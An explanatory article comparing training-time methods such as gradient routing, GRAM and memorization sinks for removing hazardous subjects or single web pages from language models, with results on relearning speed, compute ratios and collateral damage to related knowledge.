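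The filtered models are the baseline for a relearning test, because they show how long a model takes to learn biology when it has seen little or none of it. By this standard, RMU, which is applied to a model after training, hid most of the subject rather than removing it. SGTM did about as well as leaving biology out of the training data.

But the SGTM model was also somewhat worse in general, and a worse model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched the SGTM model on general text. The SGTM model then needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, so some of the biology had probably survived in a form that was easy to restore.

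### Why not leave the text out?

SGTM has little advantage over filtering when the labels are perfect and only the model after deletion matters. Filtering resists relearning just as well and doesn't impair the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues also found filtering to be the most robust method when every target story had a label.

The case for routing depends partly on how inaccurate the labels are. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data. A developer who filters less strictly leaves more hazardous text in the training data, and absorption can then reduce the harm.

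The other attraction is that one training run could produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. With SGTM's standard settings, the complete model is weak in biology. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model performed on biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because just one attention head and 64 neurons per layer could learn from the labelled articles. When more neurons were reserved and some shared weights could also learn from biology text, its performance matched that of an ordinary model trained with 30% less compute before deletion and 88% less after it. The restricted model therefore retained slightly more biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered data.

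Neither approach stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. This could matter for a page of hazardous biology, but a user who already has Ilse Varga's address gains nothing by giving it to the model.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related design on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The method, GRAM, adds four small MLPs to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's MLPs. In the main experiments, it also updated the shared weights half the time.

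They scored each model by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. A model with a ratio of 1 performs as well as the ordinary model, and a low ratio on a removed subject means little knowledge of it remains. Even a model that never sees a subject scores above zero on it, because it learns general language from everything else.

At 800 million parameters, GRAM with the module for a subject switched off had about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained on data filtered to exclude it. It also regained that knowledge about as slowly when retrained on half a million tokens from the subject. The same retraining restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had removed from a model after training. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM removed more of each subject relative to what an ordinary model learned.

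In another test, with a 400-million-parameter model, half of the data had no labels. GRAM's compute ratio was 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering, and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 for filtering. Absorption probably explains these results, and Roland and colleagues favour that explanation, though they didn't investigate it directly.

A simpler method did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a separate, removable LoRA module for each subject. Replacing GRAM's small MLPs with LoRA modules changed its results little, so the architecture of the removable part seems to matter less than keeping the subject out of the shared weights. GRAM did better when labels were missing and when several modules were active at once.

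These results make it much more likely that the method works beyond toy models, but they aren't a fully independent replication, since Alex Cloud is an author of all three papers. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The largest GRAM model's score on the subject it was meant to keep didn't fit the trend, which they attribute to the model's settings.

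*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It routes unwanted behaviours into adapters on a frozen model, so it doesn't test whether knowledge learned in pretraining can be removed.

### A removable part for every page

All of these methods remove whole subjects, but Ilse Varga wants one page removed. Nobody can reserve a separate module for every page on the web.

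*Memorization Sinks* (2025) proposes a design in which some MLP neurons are always active and the rest form a pool, from which each training sequence activates a fixed subset. Text that the model memorizes through repetition collects in the pool, which the developer can switch off. Every repetition of a sequence must activate the same subset, so the separation worked less well when half of the sequence identifiers were wrong.

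*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), by the same researchers, extended the idea to individual sources. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles, each separately removable. Every MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picked the 100 sinks that were active for that article. This resembles sparse memory fine-tuning, except that the choice of neurons depends on the article's title rather than its content.

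The gradients don't need to be masked. When a fact appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and that article's sinks start to learn it. But every other article also changes the shared neurons, while a given sink is active for only one article in 80. The sinks therefore have less interference and fit the fact first. The error then disappears, so the shared neurons stop learning the fact, and whatever they had learned of it fades under later training. Facts that occur in many articles keep being reinforced in the shared neurons.

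To test whether an article could be removed, Ghosal and colleagues activated the sinks of the most similar article instead of its own. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of plausible wrong answers. Facts unique to the article mostly disappeared, while facts that other articles also contained survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods, NPO and gradient ascent, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

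They also trained a model on web text and the Harry Potter books, with one set of sinks for the books. With these sinks turned off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

For Ilse Varga, this is the most promising of the designs, but it has three difficulties:

- If a second page also contained her address, the model might treat it as shared knowledge and keep it in the neurons that are always active. A developer would have to group the two pages as one source before training.
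- To recall an article's unique facts, the model needs the article's own sinks. The tests supplied the right ones, but in ordinary use something would have to work out from the question which page to activate.
- Leaving the sinks inactive doesn't erase them. Anyone with the weights and the page's title could compute which sinks to turn back on.

The developer can permanently set an article's sinks to zero, but about 75,000 articles share each sink. One deletion would remove only 1.25% of another article's sinks on average, but 80 deletions would remove about 63% of the pool. Permanent removal on this scale would need a much larger pool or some way to repair the other articles. For a model that stays on a company's own servers, keeping the sinks inactive may be enough.

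### Separating after training, or separating everything

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) describes a method for removing the effects of corrupted training data, such as examples with wrong labels, from a finished model. The method adds new, randomly initialized weights, redirects the effects of the corrupted data to them, and then drops them. Like SGTM, it is designed for cases where nobody has found all of the bad examples. According to Shilov and colleagues, it still works when only half of them have been found. The developer doesn't have to choose what to remove before training, but REM has to move knowledge that gradient routing would have kept out of the original weights.

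An older approach separates whole models. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA training, which divides the data into shards, trains a model on each without sharing information between them, and combines their answers. If Ilse Varga's page is in one of ten equal shards, removing it requires retraining only one model, which takes roughly a tenth of the computation of retraining all ten. SISA also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start just before the slice that held her page.

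This removes the page's influence completely, whatever it contains. But no single model learns from all the data, and learning a language from a tenth of the available text would be a severe handicap. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks but needs help from other techniques, such as transfer learning, on complex ones.

Facts can also stay outside the weights, in a database that the model searches when it receives a question. Deleting Ilse Varga's record then removes her address, provided that no other record contains the address and the model never trained on her page. The model still needs a general ability to use what it retrieves, as Lampinen and colleagues showed in experiments on episodic memory. A database also doesn't help remove the facts that a model absorbs while it learns language from ordinary web text, and the hard cases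 come from those facts.

### Related knowledge

Separating knowledge within a network doesn't determine what belongs to a subject. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and hope only for a better trade-off. In the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model lost 38% on related subjects when biology was removed.

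Training can still reduce the overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six copies of the Wikipedia model, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The more steps used SGTM, the further apart the final-layer activations for biology and other subjects were. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods instead of deleting the reserved weights. None of these methods used information about how the models had been trained.

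With two of the unlearning methods, one of them RMU, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model did for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. SGTM may have changed more than the models' overlap, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, which makes this better evidence than earlier comparisons between easy and hard forget sets. The result also suggests that some preparation in training could help with later unlearning requests, even if the developer never deletes the reserved part.

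After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and behave well. Nobody knows how well the separation would survive this further training, and Roland and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues both leave the question open. If a module was active during it, the module's knowledge could leak into the shared weights.

### What separation costs

CLS theory predicts that keeping memories apart makes them less useful for generalization, and researchers have measured part of this cost. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on a separate topic could update the shared weights, in small models trained on children's stories. These are the compute ratios at the two extremes:

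| Text | Separate topics never update shared weights | Separate topics always do |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Separate topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Separate topics, module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Separate topics, module off, after retraining | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The last two rows show that a topic is hard to remove once it has trained the shared weights. The first two show that separation reduces performance, both on general stories and on the separate topics. Some of this reduction is probably due to lost training time. Four of the 48 topics were separate, so the shared weights missed perhaps one update in twelve, which could account for most of the drop on general stories. The larger drop on the separate topics is better evidence that they benefit from shared learning. An intermediate setting kept most of the benefits of both sharing and separation.

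Ghosal and colleagues found no loss of performance. Their model averaged 56.0% on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer of the same size, and it recalled facts from single articles about as well. This fits their design, in which every article trains the shared neurons. But the benchmarks were unlikely to reveal a small loss. On Winogrande, for example, the two models scored 53% and 51%, and guessing would score 50%.

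These experiments measured loss, recall and performance on short tests. None tested whether a model can combine a separated fact with other knowledge, as in the two-step questions that models often fail after ordinary fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues found that the two steps of such a question rely on different layers, but SGTM, GRAM and the sinks all set aside weights throughout the network, so a separated fact could in principle be used in either step. The experiments don't show whether the shared weights would learn to use facts that are available only when a module is attached.
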